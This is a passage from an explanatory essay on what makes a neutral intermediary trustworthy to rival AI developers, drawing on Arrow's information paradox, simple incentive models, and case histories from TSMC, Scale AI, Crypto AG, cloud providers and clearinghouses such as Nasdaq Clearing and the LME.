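# What makes a neutral intermediary trustworthy to competing AI developers

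## Why rival AI developers might share secrets, and what they risk

A neutral intermediary is a body that handles secrets or obligations for competing firms and favours none of them. Many industries rely on one. Traders settle through a clearinghouse, which stands between buyer and seller and guarantees the deal. Software firms leave source code with an escrow agent, who releases it only under agreed conditions. Pilots report their own mistakes to a confidential system that their employers do not run.

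Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have fewer such bodies, and theirs are newer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers and staff, yet each holds information that would help the others build safer systems. In 2023 leading AI companies promised the White House to work toward sharing information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to bypass safeguards. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) quotes the pledge in full. The promise is much harder to keep for some kinds of secrets than for others.

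### What the secrets are worth to a rival

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model, so stealing the weights comes close to stealing the product. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write that weights could be worth billions of dollars and warn that one compromised insider could steal years of research in minutes. No developer needs a rival's weights to be safer, but the industry could gain storage that is more secure than any one company's servers, and a place where outsiders could test a model more deeply than its public interface allows.

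Training methods include which data to use, in what order to train, and how to make a model behave. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, expects that exchanging methods for keeping models under control would spread the effective ones quickly and save developers from repeating each other's work. But a method for making a model follow instructions reliably also makes it a better product, which gives the firm that found it a reason to keep it secret.

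Before a launch, developers also measure what a new model can do, such as whether it can help with a cyberattack. Pooling these unreleased test results would give rivals early warning and expose blind spots in any one company's tests. OpenAI and Anthropic tried something close to this in 2025, when each ran its own internal evaluations on the other's models. Felstead notes that the exercise was limited because the models were already public. Results on an unreleased model would have been more useful as a warning, but they would also have shown a competitor how strong the next product was.

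Red-teaming, or deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do, produces attack techniques. A prompt that bypasses one model's safeguards may well work on another, so a shared warning lets every developer start on a fix at once. Until they finish, anyone who obtains the warning can use the attack it describes.

Developers might also share incident records, which cover failures and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not). Gekker and colleagues write that failures found by one organisation often stay unknown to the others until they recur, and that a weakness found today may be irrelevant within months. They consulted more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, who ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among the security priorities they considered. The ranking reflects opinion, and three of the paper's authors work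 for a company that sells security testing to AI developers. They disclose this, and information sharing is not among the recommendations they say would benefit the company.

### Why rivals do not simply trade

The economist Kenneth Arrow described the basic difficulty of trading secrets in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). He wrote of information that "its value for the purchaser is not known until he has the information", and by then he has acquired it for nothing. Suppose developer A finds a prompt that defeats most safeguards and offers to swap it for something equally useful from developer B. B cannot judge the offer without seeing the prompt. Once A has shown it, B can repair its own model and has no need to give anything in return.

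Arrow's buyer can fall back on offering the average value of past information of the same type, but this underpays anyone with an unusually good secret, the kind most worth sharing. Arrow also doubted that the law could fix the problem, because a single buyer can reproduce the information at almost no cost, productive use reveals part of it, and employees carry it from firm to firm. AI researchers do move between rival firms. For example, OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer away from Google in June 2026, as Dina reported in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (2026).

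In *Arrow's Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information*, Leppälä argues that the paradox is less strict than others think, because a buyer can often know beforehand whether information is relevant, and that the real doubt is whether the seller has it and will disclose it faithfully. This seems right for much safety information. A developer knows, without seeing the details, that it would want to hear about any attack that works on its models. If so, a third party could help just by running the prompt, confirming that the attack works and telling B only that. B would still have to be willing to give something in return.

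The remaining problem is free riding, which persists even when everyone agrees on what the information is worth. In an invented case with five developers, filing an incident report costs a developer $1 million in staff time and exposure, and saves each of the other four $500,000. The report is worth twice what it costs, but the developer that files it gets none of the benefit. If all five file one report, each comes out $1 million ahead. But a developer that reads the other four reports and files none comes out $2 million ahead.

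Safety spending has the same incentive problem. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry, and that each firm will take much less care than it should because its competitors would bear most of the losses. For information sharing, Gekker and colleagues point to remedies already used in other sectors, such as charging membership fees and making access conditional on reporting. But someone has to track what each member contributes and decide whether a report with little detail counts, and competitors are badly placed to do that for one another.

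### The decision to share

A simple inequality puts these pressures together. A firm shares a secret when

b > p·L + q·R

Here b is the benefit the firm itself expects from sharing, p is the chance that the secret leaks, L is the competitive loss if it does, q is the chance that sharing brings legal trouble, and R is the loss from that trouble.

Suppose, for illustration, that b is $2 million, p is 2%, L is $50 million, q is 5% and R is $30 million. The expected loss from a leak is $1 million and the expected legal cost is $1.5 million. The total of $2.5 million is more than b, so the firm withholds. If q halves to 2.5%, perhaps because a regulator has published clear guidance, the expected legal cost falls to $0.75 million. The total is then $1.75 million, which is less than b, so the firm shares.

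If the chance of a leak were halved instead, with p at 1% and q back at 5%, the two terms would add up to the $2 million benefit and the firm would be indifferent. The legal term alone is $1.5 million, so better security would have to push p below 1% before the firm shared.

For model weights, the balance reverses. If L is $5 billion, a 2% chance of a leak costs $100 million in expectation, and p would have to fall to 0.02% to bring the leak term back to $1 million. A firm might share its incident reports on a promise of discretion, but handing over its weights on the same promise would be reckless.

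The formula treats the firm as indifferent to risk, but a company facing a loss that could ruin it will demand more than the expected value. The formula also treats p and q as known, when in practice managers guess them. Felstead points out that the mere possibility of a competition-law case can deter cooperation even when the fear has little basis. The company's decision therefore depends on its lawyers' estimate of q.

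An intermediary can improve every term. It can raise b by admitting only firms that contribute, lower p by handling secrets carefully, and reduce L by passing on less than it receives. It can also make matters worse, because a store of everyone's secrets is a better target than any one company's files. Gekker and colleagues make this point and want the sharing infrastructure protected as a high-value asset.

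### Four jobs and five questions

People use "trusted third party" for bodies that do at least four different jobs, each of which exposes members to a different kind of harm.

| Job | What the intermediary receives | How it could hurt a member |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pool reports | Accounts of incidents, attacks and fixes | A report leaks, or readers work out who filed it |
| Test systems | Access to a model, sometimes before release | A rival learns what the next model can do |
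| Hold assets | Custody of something valuable, such as weights, with no need to examine it | Theft, or release before the agreed conditions hold |
| Set rules | Fewer secrets, but power over every member | Rules that suit some members and burden others |

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* advises against combining these jobs in one organisation, though doing so is very tempting because the same experts are useful for all of them. It recommends keeping the writing of safety specifications, the upkeep of testing infrastructure and the evaluations separate in both structure and funding.

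Whatever the job, a developer deciding whether to hand something over can ask the same five questions.

1. Does the intermediary gain from misusing the secret? A testing company that also builds models has an obvious reason to look too closely. So, less obviously, does one that depends on a single developer for most of its income.
2. What may the intermediary and the recipients do with the secret, and at what penalty? A member that learns of a rival's weakness could repair its own model or brief its sales team. Rules matter only if breaking them costs more than it earns.
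3. Who can force it to disclose? Courts, regulators and legislators may all be able to demand records, whatever the intermediary has promised.
4. How much must it see? An evaluator may need the model itself, while a body that counts incidents may need only a category and a date. What it never receives it cannot leak.
5. Who can check that it kept its word? Misuse of a secret often leaves no trace the owner can see. A developer whose rival fixes a flaw a week after a confidential report has no way of telling coincidence from a leak.

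### A private body or a regulator

Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a "demonstrably neutral" private body is better placed "at the margin" than a government agency to pass safety information between developers. Ball reasons that safety work uses scarce computing power, so developers could save effort by sharing what they learn. Doing so directly risks breaching antitrust law, so a third party has to carry the information, and every firm has to trust that party because the information is commercially sensitive. Firms would find a government agency harder to trust, since they would fear that an aggressive regulator, or another agency that gained access to the files, might use the information against them. Ball's example of a private intermediary is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body through which member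 companies share safety information.

Dean Ball wrote this proposal as a think-tank researcher. OpenAI has since hired him to lead a policy team, as Dina's report also notes, so he now works for one of the firms the proposal would cover. His argument predates the job and should be judged on its merits. The claim is modest and depends mostly on the word "demonstrably", because private ownership removes one reason for distrust but is not evidence of neutrality. Private ownership also doesn't guarantee that files stay confidential, since a court can order a private body to produce documents too.

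The standard objection is capture, meaning that a body comes to serve the firms it is supposed to oversee. Ball describes how this can happen to government regulators even without corruption: the firms know more than the regulator, the two sides talk constantly, and the regulator begins to defer to the firms. The same applies to a private body, which may also depend on its members for money and staff. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) adds a democratic concern, that relying too heavily on industry for technical standards leaves decisions about values to people voters cannot remove. Hadfield and Clark's earlier work on competing private regulators inspired Ball's scheme, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.

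Capture is a different failure from leaking. A body that its members control may guard their secrets perfectly, because they want it to, while writing rules that hurt outsiders or withholding information from the public. Ball's argument is therefore strongest for pooling reports and weakest for setting rules. But when a few large members dominate, a smaller developer has reason to doubt both the rules and the confidentiality. The issue is current, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

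Ball proposes several safeguards. Staff might have to sell their holdings in AI companies, recent industry employees could not sit on the board, and a cap would limit the share of staff with an industry background. A government commission would license several competing private bodies and could revoke the licence of a negligent one. Every developer that body had certified would then lose its protection from lawsuits over misuse by customers, which gives careful firms a reason to avoid a lax overseer.

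In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) models his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Thomas wants an AI body with a similar independent majority and a government supervisor that can examine and sanction it. He would also let the supervisor decide which companies count as frontier developers, because established firms would choose a definition that suits them.

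Both designs bring the government back in to guard against capture, so a developer's secrets might again reach a regulator. The risk depends on what the supervisor may demand. It can check that a board has enough independent members without seeing any secrets, but to find out why the body ignored a warning, it would probably have to read the warning and learn which company sent it.

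## Neutrality through ownership and income: foundries and data suppliers

An intermediary's incentive to misuse secrets depends largely on who owns and pays the intermediary. Chip designers have dealt with this problem for decades. Apple, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm compete in several markets, yet all four send their most valuable designs to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC months before the products go on sale.

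### A factory with no products of its own

TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. The foundry first gives the designer a confidential kit of rules and software models describing what its machines can build. The designer uses the kit to draw a layout, a confidential file that sets out the shapes on every layer of the chip, and sends it to the foundry. The foundry checks the layout against its rules, makes a set of masks that act as stencils for light, and prints the layers one by one onto silicon wafers, which takes months.

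By the time it is producing a customer's chip, the foundry holds the complete physical layout of an unreleased product. It also knows how many wafers the customer ordered, when the customer wants them and what fraction of the chips work. A competing phone maker could infer a launch date and a sales forecast from the order book alone.

TSMC says the "dedicated" or pure-play foundry, which makes only other firms' chips, began with its own founding in 1987. By its own count, it made 12,682 products for 534 customers in 2025. Its main promise is that it will not design or sell chips under its own name. Customers can easily check this, because the industry would notice if TSMC sold its own processors in large numbers. The promise also removes the most obvious use for a stolen design, since TSMC has no product of its own to improve, though it could still pass one customer's layout to another. TSMC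 also keeps customers' files apart, opens them only to employees who need them, and restricts camera phones inside its plants.

Samsung also runs a foundry, but it sells phones and designs processors as well. It made the chips for Apple's early iPhones while becoming Apple's largest rival in phones. Apple sued Samsung in 2011 over the look and features of its phones, but did not accuse the foundry of leaking designs. Apple began moving its processors to TSMC in 2014 and had moved all the new ones by 2016. Samsung made its foundry a separate business unit in 2017. Some competitors have used the foundry despite the rivalry, including Qualcomm, whose phone processors compete with Samsung's. Tesla, which has little reason to fear Samsung as a rival, signed a $16.5 billion foundry contract with it in 2025.

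Intel has the same conflict because it sells its own processors and, since 2021, has sought outside customers for its factories, including companies that design competing chips. In 2024 it began reporting the foundry's results separately and announced a plan to make the foundry a subsidiary with its own board, which it said would give customers clearer separation from the rest of Intel. A separate board can keep the processor team away from customers' files, but the profits of both businesses still go to the same shareholders.

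In the second quarter of 2025, TSMC had about 70% of the world foundry market and Samsung about 7%. Conflicts of interest probably explain only part of that gap. TSMC also had the most advanced manufacturing process, and Samsung had struggled to produce enough working chips on its newest lines. SemiWiki, an industry site, attributes customers' trust in TSMC to its neutrality, protection of designs, reliability and technical lead. The effects of these factors can't be cleanly separated, because the neutral company was also the best manufacturer.

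### When honesty pays

A simple model shows how ownership and income work together. Suppose an intermediary earns a yearly profit V from customers who trust it, and could betray one of them once for a gain of G. The customers find out with probability q, and if they do, they all leave from the next year on. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much a dollar of next year's profit is worth today, allowing for the chance that the business will not exist next year.

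The future profits at stake are δV + δ²V + δ³V and so on, which add up to δV/(1−δ). The intermediary loses them only if someone catches it, so honesty pays when

q·δ·V/(1−δ) ≥ G

An intermediary with a yearly profit of $10 million and a discount factor of 0.9 has future profits worth $90 million today. If betrayal has a 0.5 chance of being detected, and detection would end those profits, the expected loss is $45 million. The intermediary will therefore resist betrayal until the gain exceeds $45 million.

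| Yearly profit V | Discount factor δ | Detection chance q | Largest gain the intermediary will resist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 million | 0.9 | 0.5 | $45 million |
| $10 million | 0.9 | 1 | $90 million |
| $10 million | 0.5 | 0.5 | $5 million |
| $10 million | 0.99 | 0.5 | $495 million |
| $222 million | 0.9 | 0.5 | about $1 billion |

A secret worth $1 billion to a buyer is therefore far more than a small company living on fees can be trusted with, even if it looks honest. Certain detection would only double the value at which selling becomes profitable. Even an extremely patient owner, with δ at 0.99, would sell. To protect the secret through profits alone, customers would have to pay enough to leave the intermediary $222 million a year.

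Damages deter betrayal only up to the amount the intermediary can pay. If the intermediary also had to pay a sum D on discovery, the left side of the condition would grow by q·D. With the original numbers, D would have to be about $1.9 billion to deter a $1 billion betrayal, and a company that earns $10 million a year cannot pay that. Somebody would have to put up the money in advance or insure the payment.

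An intermediary that expects to close, run out of funding or sell itself to a competitor has a low discount factor, δ, so customers can infer little from its good record about what it will do next. V can also be misleading when most of it comes from one customer, because the intermediary might survive betraying a small client to please the large one. The same concern applies to evaluators paid by the developers they test and to an industry forum funded by its members.

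TSMC does well on both sides of the inequality. G is small because TSMC sells no chips of its own, and V is very large. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC reported revenue of NT$1,046 billion and an operating margin of 54%, or an operating profit of roughly $18 billion. Four such quarters, with δ at 0.9 and q at 0.5, give a threshold of more than $300 billion. But the model assumes that customers leave when they discover a betrayal, and TSMC has 70% of the market, so most of its customers have no other factory that could take their orders. They could sue, complain, and help a competitor grow over several years. They are probably protected more by how little TSMC would gain from betraying them than by their threat to leave.

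### Employees have their own incentives

The model represents the intermediary as a single decision-maker, but an intermediary's employees may act against its owners' interests. Some TSMC engineers leaked the company's secrets even though its shareholders had strong reasons to protect them.

The secrets in this case were TSMC's own and concerned its 2-nanometre process, then its most advanced. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026) reports that Chen Li-ming left TSMC for the marketing division of Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary, which supplies TSMC with manufacturing equipment. He then asked former colleagues for technical information that would help his new employer win more orders from TSMC. According to Hong Kong China News Agency's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026), two engineers opened internal files on their work laptops and Chen Li-ming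 photographed the screens with his phone. Another engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, had no permission to use the database, so he borrowed the login of a colleague who did not know why he wanted it.

This went on from August 2023 until mid-2025. TSMC noticed irregularities and reported the case to the authorities on 8 July 2025. In April 2026 a court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison, Chen Wei-chieh to six, and the other two engineers to three and two. It fined Tokyo Electron's subsidiary NT$150 million (about $4.8 million), a penalty the company could avoid by paying NT$100 million to TSMC and the rest to the treasury. The Supreme Court rejected the appeals of the two defendants with the longest sentences on 30 July 2026, which made the sentences final.

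Tokyo Electron said it had found no evidence that the technology reached third parties, though Focus Taiwan also reports that investigators found TSMC material still in the subsidiary's cloud storage. The court found that the company had supervised Chen poorly and that he had acted "in pursuit of his personal job performance", as quoted in ARY News' *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer in trade secrets case*.

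TSMC's ownership could not have prevented this. Chen stood to gain a better year at work, and the loss fell on a company he had already left. The leak also ran for nearly two years at a company that spends heavily on protecting secrets, so a detection chance of 0.5 may be too high for someone who photographs a screen. The recipient was a supplier that wanted to sell TSMC more machines, which is a less obvious danger than a rival. An AI intermediary would face similar problems, especially because AI developers would want to hire its staff. Prison sentences should deter some of them, but they have not ended the problem at TSMC. *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (James, 2026) reports that prosecutors have since indicted a former deputy manager for allegedly copying 21 confidential documents.

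### Scale AI after Meta's investment

The AI industry had its own test of neutral ownership in June 2025, involving Scale AI. Scale hires people, some with doctorates, to write and grade the examples that AI developers use to refine their models. Customers often send it proprietary data and prototype products. Their orders also reveal what they are working on, since a developer that commissions thousands of chemistry problems is probably trying to improve its model's chemistry. Fenkell (2026), of Scale, writes in *Training Data Is a National Security Asset* that training data reflects the priorities of the labs that commissioned it.

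Meta, which builds its own models, paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired its founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. Customers had stayed when Meta and Amazon bought small stakes in 2024, but they started leaving within days of this deal. Ada Derana's *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025), a reprinted Reuters story, cites five sources on Google's plan to leave. Google had spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, around a sixth of Scale's revenue, and had planned to spend $200 million in 2025. It was already talking to Scale's competitors that week. Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI were also pulling back. The sources said Meta's rivals feared that Meta would learn their research priorities and plans.

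OpenAI's departure is weaker evidence. Its finance chief first indicated that it would keep working with Scale. Days later, the company confirmed that it was phasing the work out, saying it had begun to do so before Meta's investment because it needed more specialised data (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*). According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment*, OpenAI denied that the decision had anything to do with Meta seeing its trade secrets. Google, too, had been looking for additional suppliers for over a year.

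None of these customers publicly blamed the loss of neutrality. Google and Microsoft declined to comment to Reuters, and xAI did not respond. Jonathan Siddharth, who runs the competing data supplier Turing, made the plainest statement, telling Reuters that for leading labs "neutrality is no longer optional, it's essential". He had an obvious interest in their believing it. Still, the timing of Google's move is hard to explain except by the loss of neutrality, because a customer diversifying at its own pace doesn't usually try to leave all its key contracts in the week its supplier's ownership changes.

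Scale replied quickly, promising in *What Meta's Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors* (Lennon and Levinson, 2025) that Meta would have no access to Scale's internal systems or to customers' confidential information. Scale would keep each customer's data isolated, and outside firms would continue to test its security. Meta's shares carried no votes, and Wang would remain on the board but take no part in daily operations. Conflict-of-interest rules would require him to step aside where necessary.

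There is no public evidence that Scale passed anything to Meta, so the customers were reacting to a change in incentives. An owner with a 49% stake bears only 49% of the profit lost in a scandal, but it keeps the whole benefit of using a rival's secret in its own business. In the earlier example, this would cut the threshold from $45 million to about $22 million. Meta had no voting power to order a betrayal, but it employed a Scale director who had run the company for years and knew its people well.

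Each customer that leaves also reduces V, which gives the intermediary less reason to protect the remaining customers and gives them more reason to leave. Scale's new management shifted investment towards building AI applications for large companies and governments. Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, reported that this business was on track to overtake the data business within 18 months. The shift may be good for Scale, but a company that earns a smaller share of its income from AI developers has less to lose by disappointing them.

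Scale AI cut about 14% of its staff in July 2025, but Forbes' *Inside Scale AI's Business After Meta's Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026) puts its 2025 revenue at just under $1 billion, up from $870 million. Its finance chief said in Newsio's *Scale AI's life after Meta deal has been rocky* (2025) that Scale still worked with "all the major AI labs" and that its data business had grown every month since the deal. Scale's website, however, no longer listed OpenAI, Google or xAI as customers. When Scale cut dozens more jobs in December 2026, Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, described the affected team as one that refines models for labs including OpenAI and Google. If that is right, Scale either kept some of its work for those two labs or regained it.

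Wang's position has since become harder to reconcile with the 2025 reassurances. By December 2026 he was both Scale's chairman and Meta's chief AI officer, according to Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026). Scale may well enforce its recusal rules strictly, but customers without a board seat have little way of knowing.

### When the owner is secret

Meta's stake in Scale was reported in the news, but the governments that bought cipher machines from Crypto AG had no such warning about its owners. Crypto AG was Swiss, and Switzerland's neutrality helped attract buyers who distrusted both American and Soviet suppliers. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, bought the company for about $5.75 million, hiding their ownership behind a foundation in Liechtenstein. They then had it sell machines with weakened encryption so that they could read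 the messages. More than 120 countries bought Crypto AG's equipment over the years.

The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF published the full story in 2020, using the agencies' internal histories. The Germans had left in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept control until the company's break-up in 2018. Suspicion had surfaced much earlier. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months. He knew nothing about the ownership, and he talked to the press after his release. Several governments suspended their contracts, but Iran soon resumed buying.

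In the repeated game, V hardly matters for Crypto AG, because its owners wanted the intelligence and treated the machines' profits as a bonus. Detection was also slow, because buyers could not easily tell weak encryption from strong. In 1977, after an engineer fixed the weakness in Syria's machines and the Americans found they could no longer read Syrian traffic, the company fired the engineer.

A spy agency's front company is an extreme case, and simpler frauds could also matter for an AI safety body. A testing company could take a loan from an investor in one developer, or a foundation could fund a forum with money from a single donor's shares. Members could reasonably ask the intermediary to name everyone who ultimately owns or finances it, let an outside auditor confirm the list, and give notice before control changes, with a right to withdraw their secrets first. Scale's customers would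 have benefited from that last term. Syria could not have learned from even a truthful ownership register that its machines were weak, so buyers also need some way to inspect the product.

### Cloud companies that host, fund and compete

If AI developers applied the standard that Google seems to have applied to Scale, they would leave their cloud providers. Microsoft hosts OpenAI, owned about 27% of it after a restructuring in October 2025, and builds its own models. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, supplies much of its computing power and sells a competing family of models. Google also hosts and part-owns Anthropic, and its Gemini models compete with Anthropic's Claude. Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission warned in a January 2025 report that these partnerships could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others cannot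 get.

Developers stay with cloud companies partly because they need more computing power than almost anyone else can supply. A better reason is that a cloud company can store encrypted files without reading them, whereas Scale's workers had to read what customers sent. The cloud company still learns from its billing records roughly how much computing a customer uses and when a large training run starts.

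Cloud companies also have much more to lose than Scale did. Amazon's cloud division made an operating profit of $39.8 billion in 2024. With δ at 0.9, even a 1% chance of detection would put about $3.6 billion at risk if every customer left. But not every customer would leave, since a supermarket that rents servers would have little reason to leave if Amazon looked at an AI developer's training run. If discovery cost the division 5% of its profit, the amount at risk would be about $180 million, which is small next to the value of a leading model.

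Internal barriers, the usual answer to this problem, don't reduce what a company would gain by misusing its customers' data, and the company itself polices them. The barriers forbid the cloud division to share that data with the model-building division, and access controls enforce the rule. They do reduce casual misuse, and they give an honest employee grounds to refuse a request.

Amazon's retail business shows that a written barrier can fail for a long time before the people it protects hear about it. In 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon employees had used data about independent sellers on its marketplace to develop competing products, although company policy prohibited it. Amazon opened an internal investigation, but it took journalists and a regulator to get a binding commitment. In 2022, to settle a European competition case, Amazon committed not to use sellers' non-public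 data in its own retail business. These events are not direct evidence about its cloud division, which has stricter controls and more demanding customers.

Barriers are more convincing when outsiders can test them, for example when an independent auditor reads the access logs and reports directly to the customers. The company's own assurances cannot provide that check. It also matters that customers can leave. Anthropic divides its work among Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so none of them can assume that Anthropic will stay. But a developer that spreads its models over several clouds also creates more places where someone could steal its weights.

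## Binding rules and money at risk: clearinghouses

Neutral ownership and future profits give an intermediary reasons to be honest, but its customers still have to trust its judgement when something goes wrong. Clearinghouses, which competing banks rely on to guarantee one another's contracts, reduce the need for that trust by working under rules written in advance and collecting money before anyone fails to pay. In Britain alone, they handle contracts with a face value of trillions of pounds a day, according to the Bank of England (2026), which supervises them.

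### How a clearinghouse takes over a trade

Suppose one bank agrees to buy 1,000 tonnes of metal from another in three months, at $20,000 a tonne. If the price rises, the seller has made a bad bargain and may be unable to honour it. For three months the buyer depends on the finances of a competitor whose accounts it cannot see.

A clearinghouse, which regulators call a central counterparty (CCP), removes this dependence by replacing the original contract with two new ones, a process called novation. The buyer now buys from the clearinghouse, and the clearinghouse buys from the seller on the same terms, so the buyer's contract still stands if the seller fails.

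Novation also lets debts cancel out. *Central counterparties*, a Bank of England primer by Rehlon and Nixon, gives the example of three banks. Bank A owes Bank C £8 million, Bank C owes Bank B £10 million, and Bank B owes Bank A £6 million. With a clearinghouse in the middle, A and C each pay it £2 million and B receives £4 million.

Both sides of a trade also hand over collateral, called margin. Initial margin is a deposit against the loss the clearinghouse might suffer if the member who posted it defaults. If initial margin is 10% of the trade's value, the buyer and the seller of the metal would each deposit $2 million. Variation margin settles gains and losses as the price moves, usually every day. If the price rises to $21,000, the seller pays $1 million to the clearinghouse, which passes it to the buyer. A member in financial trouble therefore misses a payment within a day or so, long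 before the metal is due.

### A default in numbers

The price then jumps again, and the seller can't pay. The clearinghouse declares a default and looks for another bank to take over the seller's side of the contract, often through an auction among the surviving members. By the time it finds one, the price is $26,000. The clearinghouse has lost $5,000 a tonne since the seller's last payment, or $5 million.

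Part of the money to cover this comes from a default fund, a pool that every member pays into beforehand. The losses fall in a fixed order:

| Whose money | Available | Used | Loss still to cover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The seller's initial margin | $2 million | $2 million | $3 million |
| The seller's share of the default fund | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | $2.5 million |
| The clearinghouse's own capital | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | $2 million |
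| The other members' shares of the default fund | $10 million | $2 million | None |

The buyer receives everything the contract promised, although as a member it also loses a fifth of its share of the fund. Had the price stopped at $23,000, the seller's deposit would have covered the whole loss. A much larger loss could have emptied the fund. Many clearinghouses can then demand more money from the surviving members, up to a limit. If that isn't enough, they use the rest of their own capital, and they become insolvent if that runs out too. Clearinghouses rarely fail. *CCP failures* (2018), published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, counts three failures in 50 years, in Paris, Kuala Lumpur and Hong Kong. All three began with members missing margin calls.

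### Why competitors accept the arrangement

For every contract a clearinghouse has with a buyer, it has an equal and opposite contract with a seller. Because of this matched book, it gains nothing when prices rise or fall. TSMC's promise not to sell its own chips serves a similar purpose, but a matched book follows from the contracts themselves. The book stays matched until a member defaults and leaves the clearinghouse holding one side of a trade.

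Members also know before they join whose money will be used to cover losses, and in what order. British law prescribes that order and requires a clearinghouse to hold enough money to survive the failure of the two members that expose it to the largest losses, even in extreme market conditions. Because each member's money can be used to cover losses on the others' trades, members want entry standards that keep out firms that can't meet their margin calls.

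The clearinghouse has a reason to enforce those standards because its own capital is at risk. It could attract business by asking for less margin, but if the margin proved too small, it would lose money before its surviving members did. British rules set this first layer of capital at 25% of the clearinghouse's capital requirement. The Bank of England's *Ensuring the resilience of CCPs* (2025) proposed a second layer of the same size, which would absorb losses alongside the members' fund.

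Some evidence suggests that this incentive works. Huang and Takáts (2024) found that clearinghouses with more of their own capital in the loss order modelled their risks more conservatively, while other kinds of capital showed no significant association. This doesn't prove cause and effect, because cautious clearinghouses may choose to put more at stake. But we would expect this difference between kinds of capital if the incentive mattered.

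Public supervisors then check whether the money would be enough. For its 2025 stress test, the Bank of England generated 50,000 market scenarios, kept about 1,000 of the most severe, and assumed in each that a clearinghouse's two most damaging member groups defaulted. Only ten scenarios exhausted the money that British clearinghouses had collected in advance, and those involved shocks well beyond the historical worst. Clearinghouses faced a real test in April 2025, after American trade announcements. The Bank of England told the government that variation margin requirements rose by 149% and that members met them.

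### One trader's default at Nasdaq Clearing

Einar Aas, a Norwegian trader, had bet that Nordic and German electricity prices would move closer together. Weather forecasts and a change in German carbon policy pushed them apart, and on 10 September 2018 he failed to pay a margin call from Nasdaq Clearing in Sweden. The clearinghouse declared him in default the next morning and auctioned his portfolio among four other members.

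The sale left a loss of €114 million beyond Aas's collateral, according to BIS's *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018). Nasdaq Clearing's own capital covered the first €7 million. The remaining €107 million came from a €166 million fund that the other members had paid into, so firms with no part in the bet lost nearly two-thirds of the fund. They refilled it within a week, according to GFMI, and Nasdaq replaced its own €7 million immediately. Thursfield's *Nasdaq Clearing to review processes after default* (2018) reports that Nasdaq also added €19 million to the resources available to absorb losses.

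The loss order worked as written, but the margin had been too low. Nasdaq Clearing had cut Aas's margin by 50% because it assumed the two electricity prices would keep moving together. It also charged him nothing extra for holding a large part of a shrinking market, where his position would be expensive to sell. BIS says it is unclear why the margin was set this way, but notes a suggestion that competition between clearinghouses may affect how they set margin.

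Size alone doesn't explain the loss from Aas's default. When Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, its London-cleared interest-rate contracts had a face value of $9 trillion, but closing them used about a third of the margin held. Lehman's positions were fairly balanced and were in a much larger market. Nasdaq Clearing lost €7 million of its own money in Aas's default, about 6% of the total, which seems a weak penalty for a mistake that cost its members fifteen times as much.

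### The cancelled nickel trades

The London Metal Exchange (LME) and its clearinghouse, LME Clear, faced a harder decision in March 2022. Several firms, including the Chinese company Tsingshan, had large short positions in nickel, which would lose money if the price rose. The price rose after Russia invaded Ukraine, and firms buying nickel to limit their losses pushed it higher. Many of the largest positions were in private contracts that the exchange could not see.

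The three-month nickel price rose from just under $30,000 a tonne to $48,078 on 7 March, and reached $101,365 at 06:08 the next morning. According to the Court of Appeal's *Elliott Associates LP v The London Metal Exchange* (2024), LME Clear calculated that members would owe another $19.75 billion of margin by 09:00. Executives expected at least five members to default and feared that at least four more might. The LME suspended nickel trading at 08:15.

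The executives then discussed three ways to let the morning's trades stand. They could charge margin at the new prices, charge it at the previous day's closing price, or change the prices of the trades. They rejected all three, and at 12:05 the LME announced it was cancelling every nickel trade made since midnight. Mining Weekly's *Hedge fund Elliott loses appeal against dismissal of LME nickel lawsuit* puts the cancelled trades at $12 billion.

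The exchange argued that the alternative was worse. A clearinghouse that takes over a defaulter's short position has to buy nickel to close it, which raises the price and can cause further defaults. Adrian Farnham, LME Clear's chief executive, said this could be described as a "death spiral". Using the old price for margin would have left LME Clear with too little collateral for trades made at the new price. The LME's rules also let it cancel trades where it "considers it appropriate", and every trader, including clients who traded through a member, had accepted those rules.

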